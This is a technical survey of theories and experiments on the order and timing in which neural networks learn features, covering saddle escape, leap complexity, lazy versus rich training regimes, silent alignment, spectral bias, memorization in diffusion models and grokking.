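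For linear attention, their analysis largely answers how far the data still determine the order of learning. The model is a single attention layer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. A dormant head has the highest utility when its key and query weights align with the direction of greatest input variance that no active head has captured yet (the next principal component). This direction is the same for every dormant head, so the data determine which component is learned next. Chance determines which head learns it and affects how long the plateau lasts. The components are learned in decreasing order of variance λ, and the highest possible utility is proportional to λ².

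This ranking requires that the heads have time to align before one of them starts growing rapidly, which the limit of vanishing starting weights guarantees. If the starting weights are small but nonzero and two components have nearly equal variance, the ranking should become less reliable, much as it does in a linear network. If the variances are exactly equal, the plateaus remain but the data don't determine a ranking.

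The main nonlinear result is about modular addition, which means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after division by p. Kunin and colleagues represent each number a by rotating a template, which is a list of p values, by a places. The network has to output the template rotated by a + b places, and its hidden units square their inputs. Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier coefficients give the size of each wave. Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron's utility has no local maximum except at the frequency with the largest coefficient, and that the utility there is proportional to the cube of that coefficient. Once a group of neurons has learned this frequency, the remaining neurons' utility has the same form without that frequency. The network therefore learns the frequencies in decreasing order of coefficient size.

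In the simulation, p was 20 and the template had coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. Gradient descent on a network of 18 neurons learned the frequencies in that order. AGF, run from the same starting weights, reproduced the order and closely matched the timing. The formula alone gives only a lower bound on the waiting times, because it assumes that neurons align instantly.

Several steps between AGF and real training remain unproved. Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF converges to gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For modular addition, they assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active together, although AGF activates neurons one at a time. The ranking of frequencies is therefore derived for an idealized process, and simulations support applying it to gradient descent.

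The ranking also depends on how the experimenter encodes the numbers. Most earlier work on modular addition gives each number its own input, which amounts to using a template with a single spike. A spike's Fourier coefficients are all equal, so the theorem doesn't rank any frequency above another for this encoding, and the order must come from the random starting weights.

### Leaving the first saddle point in a deep network

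AGF covers only two-layer networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, allow any depth but follow training only to the end of the first plateau. Their networks have a single output and smooth activation functions that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and any later layers start at an ordinary size. Let Γ be the length of the vector E[yx], the average of target times input. They prove that, for small ε, the time to escape is proportional to

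- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r ≥ 3.

The second and third cases are the logarithmic and power-law plateaus of deep linear networks, except that they depend on the number of small layers instead of the total depth. In a chain with one weight per layer, r small weights of equal size w each grow at a rate proportional to Γw^(r−1), and integrating this rate until w reaches a fixed size gives all three cases. Adding ordinary-sized layers changes only the constant of proportionality, so a deep network with two small layers has a logarithmic delay, as a two-layer network does.

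In a linear network, an exact conservation law keeps layers equal if they start equal. The proof can't rely on this law because a nonlinear activation σ breaks it by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. For tanh, this expression is about −2z³/3, which is less than a thousandth in magnitude when z = 0.1. Rawal and DeWeese show that the total error from this stays small until the network has left the saddle point.

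This timing prediction has one unknown constant, which Rawal and DeWeese fitted from a single condition and then used to predict the timing in the others. They also tested the prediction on two image data sets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), measuring Γ directly from the training data. A constant fitted at one starting scale on MNIST gave accurate escape times for other scales and for CIFAR-10, including when the target was the class label. The predictions also held for gradient descent with finite steps and for training on random batches of examples, although the proof covers only gradient flow.

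The law covers only the first escape because small weights make the network almost linear in its input, so it can detect only the single vector E[yx]. Suppose a teacher network computes the target from several nonlinear features, each depending on a different input direction. The student's weights grow along one direction that mixes them all, and its overlaps with the features rise together in fixed proportions, so it doesn't learn the strongest feature first. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the features are perpendicular, a feature with twice the weight in the teacher has twice the overlap with the student throughout the escape.

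Two features can also cancel each other if they point in nearly opposite directions, or if they point the same way but have opposite signs. E[yx] is then short and the plateau is long, however strong each feature is by itself. Rawal and DeWeese compared Γ with measures that combine the features' strengths but ignore the angles between them. Predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, and those from the other measures by 38% to 49%.

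A theory of staging is consistent with a proof that features leave together. In a linear network, the rank of the input–output correlation limits the number of stages. This correlation is a matrix when the network has several outputs, but with one output it is a single vector, so there is only one direction to learn. Nonlinear units don't add another while the weights are tiny. Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether several outputs would bring the stages back in their setting. They also don't rule out that the network learns the nonlinear parts of the features one by one after the escape. By then the layers' weights have changed size, so the same analysis can't simply be repeated. The theory doesn't cover a target with no linear correlation with its inputs, such as the product of two independent inputs, because its Γ is zero.

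ReLU networks fall outside it too, since ReLU has a corner at zero and no smooth approximation there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) instead uses the fact that rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms only rescales its output. Near the origin, the overall direction of the weights therefore settles first, and then the weights grow along that direction. This escape direction has a definite speed, and the escape time depends on the starting size of the weights as it does in a smooth network whose layers all start small.

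Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the fastest escape direction, the later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, every singular value after the first is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4), so the layers approach rank one slowly with depth. The later layers also behave almost linearly. In smooth networks, every layer is close to rank one during the first escape, but the early layers of a ReLU network need not be. Bantzis and colleagues give a small data set for which the best first layer has rank two and every later layer has rank one.

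The bound is useful mainly for extremely deep networks. Its constant depends on how close the fastest escape speed comes to the largest value that the size of the data and the gradient allow. If the speed is half of that value, the bound on the share of a layer outside its leading direction falls below 100% only after about layer 450. Real networks may be much closer to rank one than the bound guarantees, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are.

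The theorem also describes the fastest escape direction, but the argument about training shows only that the weights approach some escape direction, which may not be the fastest. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks then visit further saddle points, with a narrow "bottleneck" in their middle layers that widens at each stage. For deep ReLU networks, it is therefore still a conjecture that learning proceeds in stages after the first escape, and the theory doesn't yet predict the order in which they learn features.

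### A simple model that fits better than it should

*A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) takes a less rigorous approach. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network, and an ODE is an ordinary differential equation.) It replaces the two-layer network with a model that is easier to solve and checks how well the model's predictions match real training. The model first multiplies the input by a trainable matrix A. A fixed operation then lists the resulting values, all their pairwise products, triple products and so on, and a trainable vector B weights the items in the list. The model can learn features because A is trained; if A never changed, this would be a kernel method.

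When the target has only a few terms, the model reduces to a few numbers. Let zᵢ be input i divided by its standard deviation. If the target is the product zᵢzⱼ, the model's output is c·b·aᵢaⱼ times the target, where aᵢ and aⱼ are the first-layer weights on the two inputs, b is the output weight, and c is a constant proportional to the product of the inputs' standard deviations. Gradient flow on the loss ½(1 − c·b·aᵢaⱼ)² then predicts the whole loss curve. Terms with low-variance inputs have a small c and take longer to learn. Higher-order terms also take longer when the variances are small, as Turnbull and colleagues assume they are.

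One prediction comes from comparing this product with a pure square, zᵢ² minus its mean. Suppose the output weight b starts at zero and the first-layer weights at a₀. During the plateau, when the error has hardly changed, gradient flow gives

db/dt = c(b² + a₀²) for the product and db/dt = c(2b² + a₀²) for the square.

The 2 appears because the square uses the same first-layer weight twice, so that weight receives twice the gradient. Integrating gives learning times of π/(2ca₀) for the product and π/(2√2·ca₀) for the square, so the network learns the square √2 times faster when everything else is equal. This gap is a consequence of feature learning, since the two equations would be identical if the first-layer weights stayed at a₀, as in a lazy network. When the first-layer weights start equal, the network learns a product before a square only if the geometric mean of the product's input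 variances is more than 1.41 times the variance of the squared input.

Turnbull and colleagues tested the equation on networks of 8,192 hidden units trained on 100 inputs of unequal variance. It predicted the learning times of many linear and quadratic targets well, including the √2 gap, with slight errors for quadratic targets on high-variance inputs. They left out cubic and higher terms because the predicted training times were too long. The first-layer weights started at an ordinary size and only the output weights started at zero, so the test is closer to normal practice than the limit of vanishing weights is.

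But each of these targets had its own training run, so the agreement shows that the equation can be used to compare how long different tasks take. This is weaker evidence about the order in which one network learns several features of the same task. The reduced equation doesn't even cover a target as simple as z₁ + z₂, because two terms of the same order make the first-layer weights mix. The closest test of an order within one run used "staircase" targets, such as z₁ + z₁z₂, in which each term builds on the one before. The loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted times, but Turnbull and colleagues saw clear steps only when the variances were very unequal, by a factor of about a thousand in the two-term case.

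Turnbull and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is heuristic. They treat the hidden neurons as interchangeable, hold the neurons' random mixing of the inputs fixed, and replace the activation function with separate polynomial terms. An intermediate step includes a numerical factor for each polynomial order, which they found by experiment. They suspect a general formula for this factor but have no proof. The scalar equation follows from the simplified model, assuming that the variances are small and the target is suitably sparse.

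The model treats neurons as interchangeable, so its predictions can fail when neurons specialize. When the target was the sum of two pure squares, one in z₁ and one in z₂, about 500 of roughly 8,000 neurons became far more active than the others, and the loss fell earlier than predicted. When the target was z₁ + z₁z₂, the neurons specialized only slightly, and the prediction held. Networks solve modular addition by specializing, with each neuron tuned to one frequency. AGF can describe that task because it tracks individual neurons, which the feature ODE does not. Turnbull and colleagues leave open which targets and training settings make neurons specialize, so it is hard to know in advance whether their equation will apply to a new task.

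## Targets that feature-learning networks and kernels learn in different orders

A kernel and a rich network could learn two uncorrelated linear features in different orders, but each feature's learning time didn't depend on the other feature. The two orders can differ much more on nonlinear targets, because one part of the target can make another part easier for a network to learn.

The standard test case has d independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every function of these inputs is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct inputs such as z₂ or z₁z₄z₅. A monomial's degree is the number of inputs in it. Different monomials are uncorrelated. The target depends on only a few of the d inputs, which the learner must identify.

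A lazy, fully connected network treats all inputs alike. Its kernel therefore has the monomials as eigenfunctions, and all monomials of the same degree share an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to K(x, x), which stays fixed under the usual scaling as the number of inputs, d, grows. Since the number of monomials of degree k grows as dᵏ, each of their eigenvalues must shrink at least as fast as 1/dᵏ. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 cubic monomials and 3,921,225 quartic ones. If the eigenvalues of the two degrees have the same sum, a quartic takes about 24 times as long to learn as a cubic.

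The number of training examples needed grows in the same way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that any method with fixed features needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a target of degree k, on average over the possible choices of relevant inputs. Lower-degree terms in the target don't reduce this number.

### How a low-degree term helps a network

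In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) compared two targets of degree ten with 30 inputs, the single monomial z₁z₂⋯z₁₀ and the staircase function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂⋯z₁₀, in which each term multiplies the previous term by one new input. A five-layer ReLU network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms in order of degree, but made no progress on the monomial with the same settings.

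The difference comes from the gradients. A hidden unit computes σ(w·x), and its weights start at a size of about 1/√d. While the network's output is small, the gradient on w₁ is proportional to the average of the target times z₁σ′(w·x). If the target is the quartic z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, this average is roughly a constant times w₂w₃w₄, and that product is about 0.001 when d is 100. Each of the four weights grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other three, so training begins with a long plateau. In a staircase target, the term z₁ gives w₁ a large gradient immediately. Once w₁ has grown, the term z₁z₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, and the remaining weights grow in turn.

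Noise increases the number of examples needed to leave the plateau when every training step uses one new example. For a single monomial of degree k ≥ 3, the relevant weights grow at a rate of about ηwᵏ⁻¹ per step, where η is the step size. The weights start at 1/√d, so leaving the plateau takes T steps, where ηT is about d^(k/2−1). Over those steps, random differences between examples move each weight by about η√T, which has to stay below 1/√d. Both conditions can hold only if T is at least about dᵏ⁻¹. Learning the lone quartic therefore takes about d³ examples, compared with about d for the staircase.

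### The information exponent and leap complexity

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved this kind of rate for problems with a single unknown direction. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the learner's weight vector and that direction, which is about 1/√d at a random start. The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-constant term when the average loss is written as a power series in m around zero. Apart from further logarithmic factors, gradient descent needs on the order of

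- d examples if k = 1,
- d log d examples if k = 2,
- dᵏ⁻¹ examples if k ≥ 3.

These rates assume that the average loss falls steadily as m rises from 0 to 1, that the gradient noise is not too large, and that the step size lies in a suitable range. The algorithm rescales the weight vector to length one after every step. Once m reaches a fixed positive value, about d more examples are enough to finish, so for k ≥ 2 the initial search uses nearly all the data.

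The information exponent describes only the start of training. For targets with several terms, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced leap complexity. Put the target's monomials in some order and count how many new inputs each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest. If Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th monomial,

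Leap = min over orderings of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

A staircase has leap 1, and z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone has leap 4. For Gaussian inputs, the count includes powers, so z₁³ − 3z₁ has leap 3 even though it involves only one input. Subtracting 3z₁ removes the cubic's correlation with z₁. In one experiment with 500 Gaussian inputs, a five-layer network stayed on a plateau when it trained on this cubic, but adding z₁ to the target removed the plateau.

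Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training needs about d^max(Leap−1, 1) steps, apart from logarithmic factors and a negligible set of exceptional coefficients. Three targets of degree six show how much this can differ from the cost for a kernel:

| Target | Leap | Examples for a kernel | Examples for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂⋯z₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂⋯z₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
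| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂⋯z₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d |

Feature learning saves only one factor of d on the isolated monomial. Most of the gain on the other two targets comes from their lower-degree terms.

The theorems cover parts of this conjecture. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues studied leap-1 targets on ±1 inputs, using wide two-layer networks with the output divided by the width. They proved that leap 1 is necessary for learning with order d examples, and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. In their simulation of the large-d limit, training on z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ stalled because the weights on the three inputs stayed equal. Changing two of the coefficients to 0.99 and 1.01 fixed this.

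The 2023 theorem allows larger leaps but requires Gaussian inputs and nested terms, each of which contains all the inputs of the term before. It also requires training the first layer before the second, with a projection step to keep the first layer's weights from growing too large. Ordinary training seems to work without these changes. In a simulation with 100 inputs of ±1, a two-layer network with both layers training together learned terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14 after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 predict.

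### A target that reverses the order

In all these examples, the network still learns the lower-degree terms first. To separate leap from degree, consider the target

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₅z₆z₇.

A kernel learns the isolated cubic z₅z₆z₇ at the same time as z₁z₂z₃, and learns both before the quartic. A feature-learning network should learn the quartic after about d examples and the isolated cubic only after about d², which reverses the kernel's order for these two terms.

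This reversal is an inference from the rates, since Abbe and colleagues don't discuss this target, but the arguments in their 2022 paper come close to proving it. For large d, a wide network trained on order d examples closely follows a limiting equation in which the weights on the relevant inputs start at zero. The weights on z₅, z₆ and z₇ stay at zero because the gradient on each of them vanishes while all three are zero. The output therefore doesn't depend on these inputs, and z₅z₆z₇ averages to zero in the gradients of all the other weights. The isolated term therefore doesn't affect how the network learns the staircase, and a separate theorem guarantees that the network can learn the staircase alone.

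The simulations in the 2022 and 2023 papers don't test the reversal, because none of their targets puts degree and leap in conflict. The closest simulations use 100 inputs and staircases with missing steps. Abbe and colleagues found that a two-layer network needed about 10,000 examples to leave the plateau when z₁z₂ was missing from the four-step staircase, and about 250,000 when z₁z₂z₃ was missing too. This agrees with the claim that larger leaps take longer. But the conjectured rates, without their constants and logarithms, would give only 100 and 10,000 examples, so those constants and logarithms matter at this size.

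A small experiment might not show the reversal. The 2022 proof gives a sample bound that grows doubly exponentially with the number of relevant inputs, so it doesn't establish how large d must be for the reversal to appear. In another simulation, on a three-step staircase with 50 Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues found that a two-layer network identified the relevant inputs quickly but had difficulty fitting the terms. A five-layer network fitted them faster. If a network fits the quartic slowly enough, it could still learn the isolated cubic first. A direct test would train lazy and rich versions of one network on the five-term target at several values of d and track how much of each term each version had learned.

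### The first features to form

A staircase works because the network first finds the direction z₁, which has a linear correlation with the target. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated exactly what the first gradient step adds to an infinitely wide deep linear network. Let K be the matrix of similarities between the n training inputs, y the list of their targets and η the step size. The similarities in hidden layer ℓ change from K to

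K + (η²/n²) · [ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6] · K y yᵀ K.

The added term has rank one, so each layer gains a single feature, whose values on the training inputs are proportional to Ky. The first step of training with the fixed kernel K would also move the predictions in the direction of Ky. The factor in square brackets is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so the change is much larger in deeper layers.

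Bhandarkar and Hanin then asked when this feature improves predictions on new data. They used ridge regression, which fits the data while penalizing large weights, on the similarities before and after the step. The new predictor is always the old one multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Multiplying by this constant partly reverses the shrinkage that the penalty causes, but also amplifies noise. Without a penalty, the constant is 1, so the step doesn't change the predictor.

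Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. Their D inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. The number ρ measures how strongly the target depends on that direction, and σ² is the noise variance. If γ or ρ is zero, no step size or penalty makes the new predictor better than the best fixed-kernel one. With ψ = n/D below 1, they prove an advantage when

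(1+γψ)² / [γ(1+γ)(1−ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1+γψ)³ / [γ(1+γ)(1−ψ)³].

For ψ = 0.2 and γ = 10, this range runs from about 0.13 to 0.48. As γ grows, the lower limit falls towards 0.06 and the upper limit grows without bound. For the effect to be noticeable, the step must also be large or the layer deep.

The benefit of learning a feature early depends on what else the target contains. Feature learning doesn't help with the linear target here when all input directions have equal variance. The target has no higher-degree terms that the first feature could help the network learn, and a kernel can already learn degree-one terms easily. Feature learning has a large advantage in the staircase theorems, which use the same kind of inputs, because staircase targets do have higher-degree terms. When a nonlinear network learns such a target, finding z₁ also increases the gradient that leads to z₂.

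### How far the rates reach

The leap gives a ranking for large d, but not the constants needed to predict timing. The ranking of stages is also incomplete, because for constant step sizes the 2023 theorem gives a tight rate only for the largest leap. Abbe and colleagues obtain the right rate for each earlier stage by changing the step size between stages, but only when each leap is larger than the last. If a large leap comes before a small one, different units may be in different phases, and the plateaus can merge.

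The reversal also requires equal input variances. If z₅, z₆ and z₇ varied much more than the other inputs, both a kernel and a rich network could learn their product early. The feature ODE of Turnbull and colleagues allows for unequal variances but gives no general rule for combining variance with leap.

A more direct challenge comes from dropping the assumption that each training example is used only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that using the same batch just twice lets gradient descent beat the limits set by the information exponent and the leap for many targets. After a step on an example (x, y), the input to a hidden unit for the same x has shifted by an amount proportional to y. The next gradient on that example therefore contains a nonlinear function of y, which can correlate with the input along a direction even when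 y does not. For a standard Gaussian input z, the target y = z³ − 3z has no correlation with z, but the average of y³z is 324.

Changing the loss can have a similar effect. With squared loss and a small output, the gradient is proportional to y. With absolute error, it depends on the sign of y instead. For the same cubic, the average of sign(y)·z is about −0.44, which would lower the information exponent from 3 to 1. The exponent therefore depends on both the target and the training method. Ben Arous and colleagues also found that small changes to the activation function can greatly change how many examples are needed.

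The reversal should still occur under both changes when the inputs are ±1. Flipping the signs of z₅ and z₆ together leaves the target unchanged, so no function of y can correlate with z₅ alone or, by the same argument, with z₅z₆ or the other pairs. This fits the 2024 paper's finding that reuse doesn't help with some functions, including symmetric ones. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that repeated passes reduce the number of distinct examples needed to about d^max(Leap/2, 1). That would be d^1.5 for the isolated cubic, still more than the d for the staircase.

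The reversal is less certain with Gaussian inputs, because the sizes of the inputs carry information as well as their signs. Here y² correlates with z₅², which could reduce the number of examples needed to find the isolated cubic from about d² to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The quartic and the isolated cubic might then need similar numbers of examples, and which one was learned first would depend on the constants.

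## Experiments that vary how strongly a network learns features

The deep linear and lazy theories predict different orders because they make opposite assumptions about how much a network's features change. Experiments can vary the amount of change while keeping the architecture and data the same by adjusting the richness parameter γ, which divides the network's output. This works even in networks that nobody can solve exactly.

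In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, ResNets (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers (which treat an image as a sequence of patches). The networks learned to classify images, some with squared loss and some with cross-entropy. Every training step used fresh data, either from versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many more images or from randomly cropped and rotated photographs. These experiments drop the assumptions of linearity and a fixed kernel but still use plain gradient descent on random batches.

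### Matching the learning rate to γ

A learning rate that works for one value of γ can make training diverge or stall at another, so Atanasov and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates for each γ. The best rate was proportional to γ² when γ was small and to γ^(2/L) when γ was large, where L is the number of weight layers.

A toy model with a single weight explains both powers. Every layer has the same weight w, which starts at 1. The network's output is (w^L − 1)/γ and its target is 1, so w must grow to (1 + γ)^(1/L). In a four-layer network, this final weight is about 1.0025 when γ is 0.01 and about 10 when γ is 10,000. The curvature of the loss at this solution is L²w^(2L−2)/γ², and gradient descent is stable there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. Substituting the final weight gives a maximum learning rate proportional to γ² for small γ and to γ^(2/L)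 for large γ.

At large γ, the learning rate η must also be high enough for the network to leave its initial plateau before training ends. With three or more layers, the plateau lasts about γ/η steps. At the best learning rate, this is γ^(1−2/L) steps, where L is the number of layers, so raising γ from 100 to 10,000 makes the plateau of a four-layer network ten times as long. In a two-layer network, the plateau grows only logarithmically with γ. The training budget therefore limits how large γ can usefully be in a deep network.

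At the other end of the range, the loss curves for different small values of γ coincided once η was scaled as γ², as the lazy theory predicts. This held for both vision transformers and convolutional networks, and a γ of about 0.01 or 0.001 was small enough to produce it. Pairs of lazy networks gave nearly identical outputs on test images, and pairs of rich networks agreed closely by the end of training, but lazy networks did not agree with rich ones.

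A transformer can therefore be lazy enough for the kernel theory to apply, but few people would want to train one that way. The rich networks' loss fell faster as training went on. Given enough steps, networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1, the default setting.

### Plateaus and steps at large γ

At very large γ, Atanasov and colleagues often saw the loss stay flat for a long time and then fall in one or more sudden drops. This happened in perceptrons, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In one set of vision transformers, the loss plateaued twice more after the first drop. When they measured time as τ = ηt/γ, where t is the number of steps, networks with different large values of γ followed nearly the same early loss curve and reached the first drop together.

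This agreement confirms a timing prediction, but only for the loss as a whole. The toy model behind the prediction has one weight and one training example, so it has no separate components whose learning order could be predicted.

The staircases are evidence that the networks learn in stages, but they don't confirm the order in which components are learned, because the sweep didn't measure which component the network learned at each drop. Some of the steps in the vision transformers could come from chance differences between attention heads, as Zhang and colleagues found for linear attention.

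### Alignment before the loss falls

A network can change a great deal while its loss is flat. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) found that the kernel can become more aligned with the task during this plateau, which they called silent alignment.

The solvable case is a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and the target sβ·x, where β is a vector of length one. The weights start at a small size σ. The first layer lines up with β after a time of about 1/s, however small σ is. The output becomes noticeable only at about ln(s/σ²)/s, so smaller starting weights leave a longer gap. By then the kernel is proportional to xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′, which is twice as large along β as in other directions. After that, the kernel keeps its shape while its overall size g(t) grows.

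A kernel that changes only in size is almost as easy to analyze as a fixed one. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λG(t)), where G(t) is the integral of g up to time t. The network therefore trains like a lazy network with the learned kernel, except that its training speed varies over time. It converges to the kernel regression solution for the learned kernel, and modes with larger eigenvalues converge first. The linear example has no learning order to predict because the whole target lies along one eigenvector, but a nonlinear task can involve many eigenvectors.

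In one test, a two-layer ReLU network learned to distinguish whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel stopped changing direction at around time 50, and the loss began to fall at around 300. Regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's predictions on new images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. In a small ResNet trained with Adam on 100 whitened images, the kernel also aligned before the loss fell.

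Without whitening, the input–target correlations generally don't point along β. Small weights follow these correlations first, so the first layer has to correct its direction while the loss is falling. In 2021, Atanasov and colleagues gradually varied how uneven the input variances were on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the variances were more uneven, the kernel kept turning for longer and the final kernel matched the trained network less well, though still much better than the initial kernel did.

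Tasks with several outputs add another condition. The weakest mode must align before the strongest begins to reduce the loss, which in a two-layer linear network requires

s_max/s_min ≪ ln(s_max/u₀²),

where u₀ is the size of the starting weights. If u₀² is a millionth of s_max, the logarithm is about 14. Two modes that differ in strength by a factor of two meet this condition. A long series of well-separated modes would not, although wide separation is what makes the stages of a linear network clear.

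The 2024 sweep extended the evidence to ordinary, unwhitened images. In rich networks, the similarity between the last hidden layer's kernel and the labels usually rose before the first drop in the loss. Atanasov and colleagues divided this similarity by the size of the kernel matrix, and the result depended on how they measured that size. The similarity rose when they used the sum of the singular values, but sometimes dipped when they used two other common measures. The rise was slight in a convolutional network.

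Silent alignment doesn't provide a forecast before training, because the kernel is learned during training. Even the formula for the linear case contains β, the solution the network is trained to learn. An experimenter could measure the kernel at the end of the plateau and use it to predict the order of later learning. The 2021 experiments instead compared the final kernel with the final function.

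### Which modes appear, and when

In self-supervised learning, researchers can observe the stages of learning more directly than by looking at a loss curve. The network receives two altered versions of each image, such as two random crops, and learns to represent them by similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The loss also penalizes embeddings whose entries duplicate one another. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) solved a linear model of one such method, Barlow Twins, in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*.

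Let Γ be the matrix of correlations between the features of the two versions, with eigenvalues g₁ > g₂ > …. From small weights, the model learns direction j at time

τⱼ = ln(1/(gⱼsⱼ²))/(8gⱼ),

where sⱼ is its starting strength. The directions on which the two versions agree most strongly come first. Each one adds a dimension to the embeddings and lowers the loss by about one. The model has a single layer, so here the form of the loss causes the stages, rather than depth. In a simulation on 500 pairs of image crops, the times of the steps matched the formula closely.

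Simon and colleagues then trained 50-layer ResNets with three self-supervised methods. With small starting weights, the embeddings gained dimensions one at a time. With standard starting weights and learning rates, the stages were still visible, but with two of the methods several dimensions seemed to appear together. Initial tests of a fourth method, BYOL, didn't show the steps. These experiments are stronger evidence of staged learning than steps in the loss, because Simon and colleagues counted the dimensions.

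The evidence on which dimensions appear is weaker. Predictions from the initial kernel matched the ResNets poorly. Predictions from the kernel measured after training matched better, and their 50 dimensions captured a little over half of the space that the real embeddings spanned. This comparison treats the 50 dimensions as one set, so it doesn't test the order in which they appear.

In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) examined individual modes. They trained five models to solve the Poisson equation, −u″ = f, on 128 grid points by predicting the solution u from the function f. Solving this equation shrinks the wave with frequency k by a factor of roughly k², so u has only small high-frequency components.

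For a model with one weight matrix, the variances of the inputs set the learning order, as in any single-layer linear model, and the equation has no influence. If the variance falls as 1/k⁴, the tenth wave takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first.

For the nonlinear models, Ainslie and colleagues computed the kernel of the updates that training actually applied, including Adam's rescaling of each weight's step. They then compared its eigenvectors with waves of a single frequency. The results depended on the architecture:

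- A linear Fourier neural operator has separate weights for each frequency. When the variance of the inputs fell with frequency, each of its eigenvectors was a single wave, and it learned low frequencies first.
- In an ordinary dense network with GELU units, each eigenvector mixed many waves, much as a random direction would. Its error was about the same size at all but the lowest frequencies, and those frequencies reached their final error at about the same training step.

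The dense network's error still grew with frequency when Ainslie and colleagues divided it by the size of the true solution, because the true solution's components shrink as frequency increases. Someone who looked only at this relative error would wrongly conclude that the network had learned high frequencies more slowly. The kernel also had to include the influence of training examples on one another, because the slow directions that held the dense network's remaining error disappeared without it.

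This supports the kernel theory's choice of modes over the popular summary "low frequencies first". Ainslie and colleagues measured the kernel over the last 100 of 12,000 training steps and showed that the remaining error lay mostly in directions that this late kernel corrected slowly. Because the kernel changed during training, the result does not test the theory's forecasts or show whether the initial kernel could have predicted the order.

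Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, tested a coarser ranking in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Training uses m noisy copies of each of n images, so the data form clusters. In the lazy theory, this clustering splits the kernel's eigenvalues on the training data into two groups. For images with d pixels, the large eigenvalues are of order nm/d and correspond to features of the whole data set. The small ones are of order m and correspond to the noise that distinguishes copies of the same image. A mode with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about nm/(dλ) to learn, so the model learns general features in a time of order 1 and memorizes images in a time of order n/d. Doubling the number of images should therefore double the time before memorization.

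Experiments on photographs of faces agreed with this. Urfin and colleagues kept only the r leading modes of the exact kernel of a wide convolutional network, which approximates stopping a lazy network early. Plausible faces appeared at nearly the same r regardless of n, but the r at which the model began to copy its training images grew in proportion to n.

They then trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, on 256 images, well outside the lazy regime. During training, the share of its generated images that were copies of training images rose from zero to 86%. Its eigenvalues moved, but the gap between the two groups sharpened. In another run, they penalized large weights just enough to suppress the modes below the gap. Over 10,000 steps, the network produced no copies, whereas about half of its output was copies without the penalty. Its loss on new images was no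 worse with the penalty.

This intervention is better evidence than the eigenvalues alone because it links the small eigenvalues to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. But the ranking has only two groups, so a random guess would be right half the time. The U-Net experiment didn't measure the order within either group.

### Networks that change regime during training

A single training run can match the lazy theory at first and deviate from it later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later.

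The main example is a two-layer network whose units compute h + εh²/2, where h is the weighted sum of D inputs. The target is the square of the input's component along one direction. The initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the network therefore starts out learning linear functions 500 times as fast as quadratic ones, although the target has no linear part. It first fits its training examples with a linear function, which makes its error on new data rise. Later its weights turn towards the target's direction, and that error falls.

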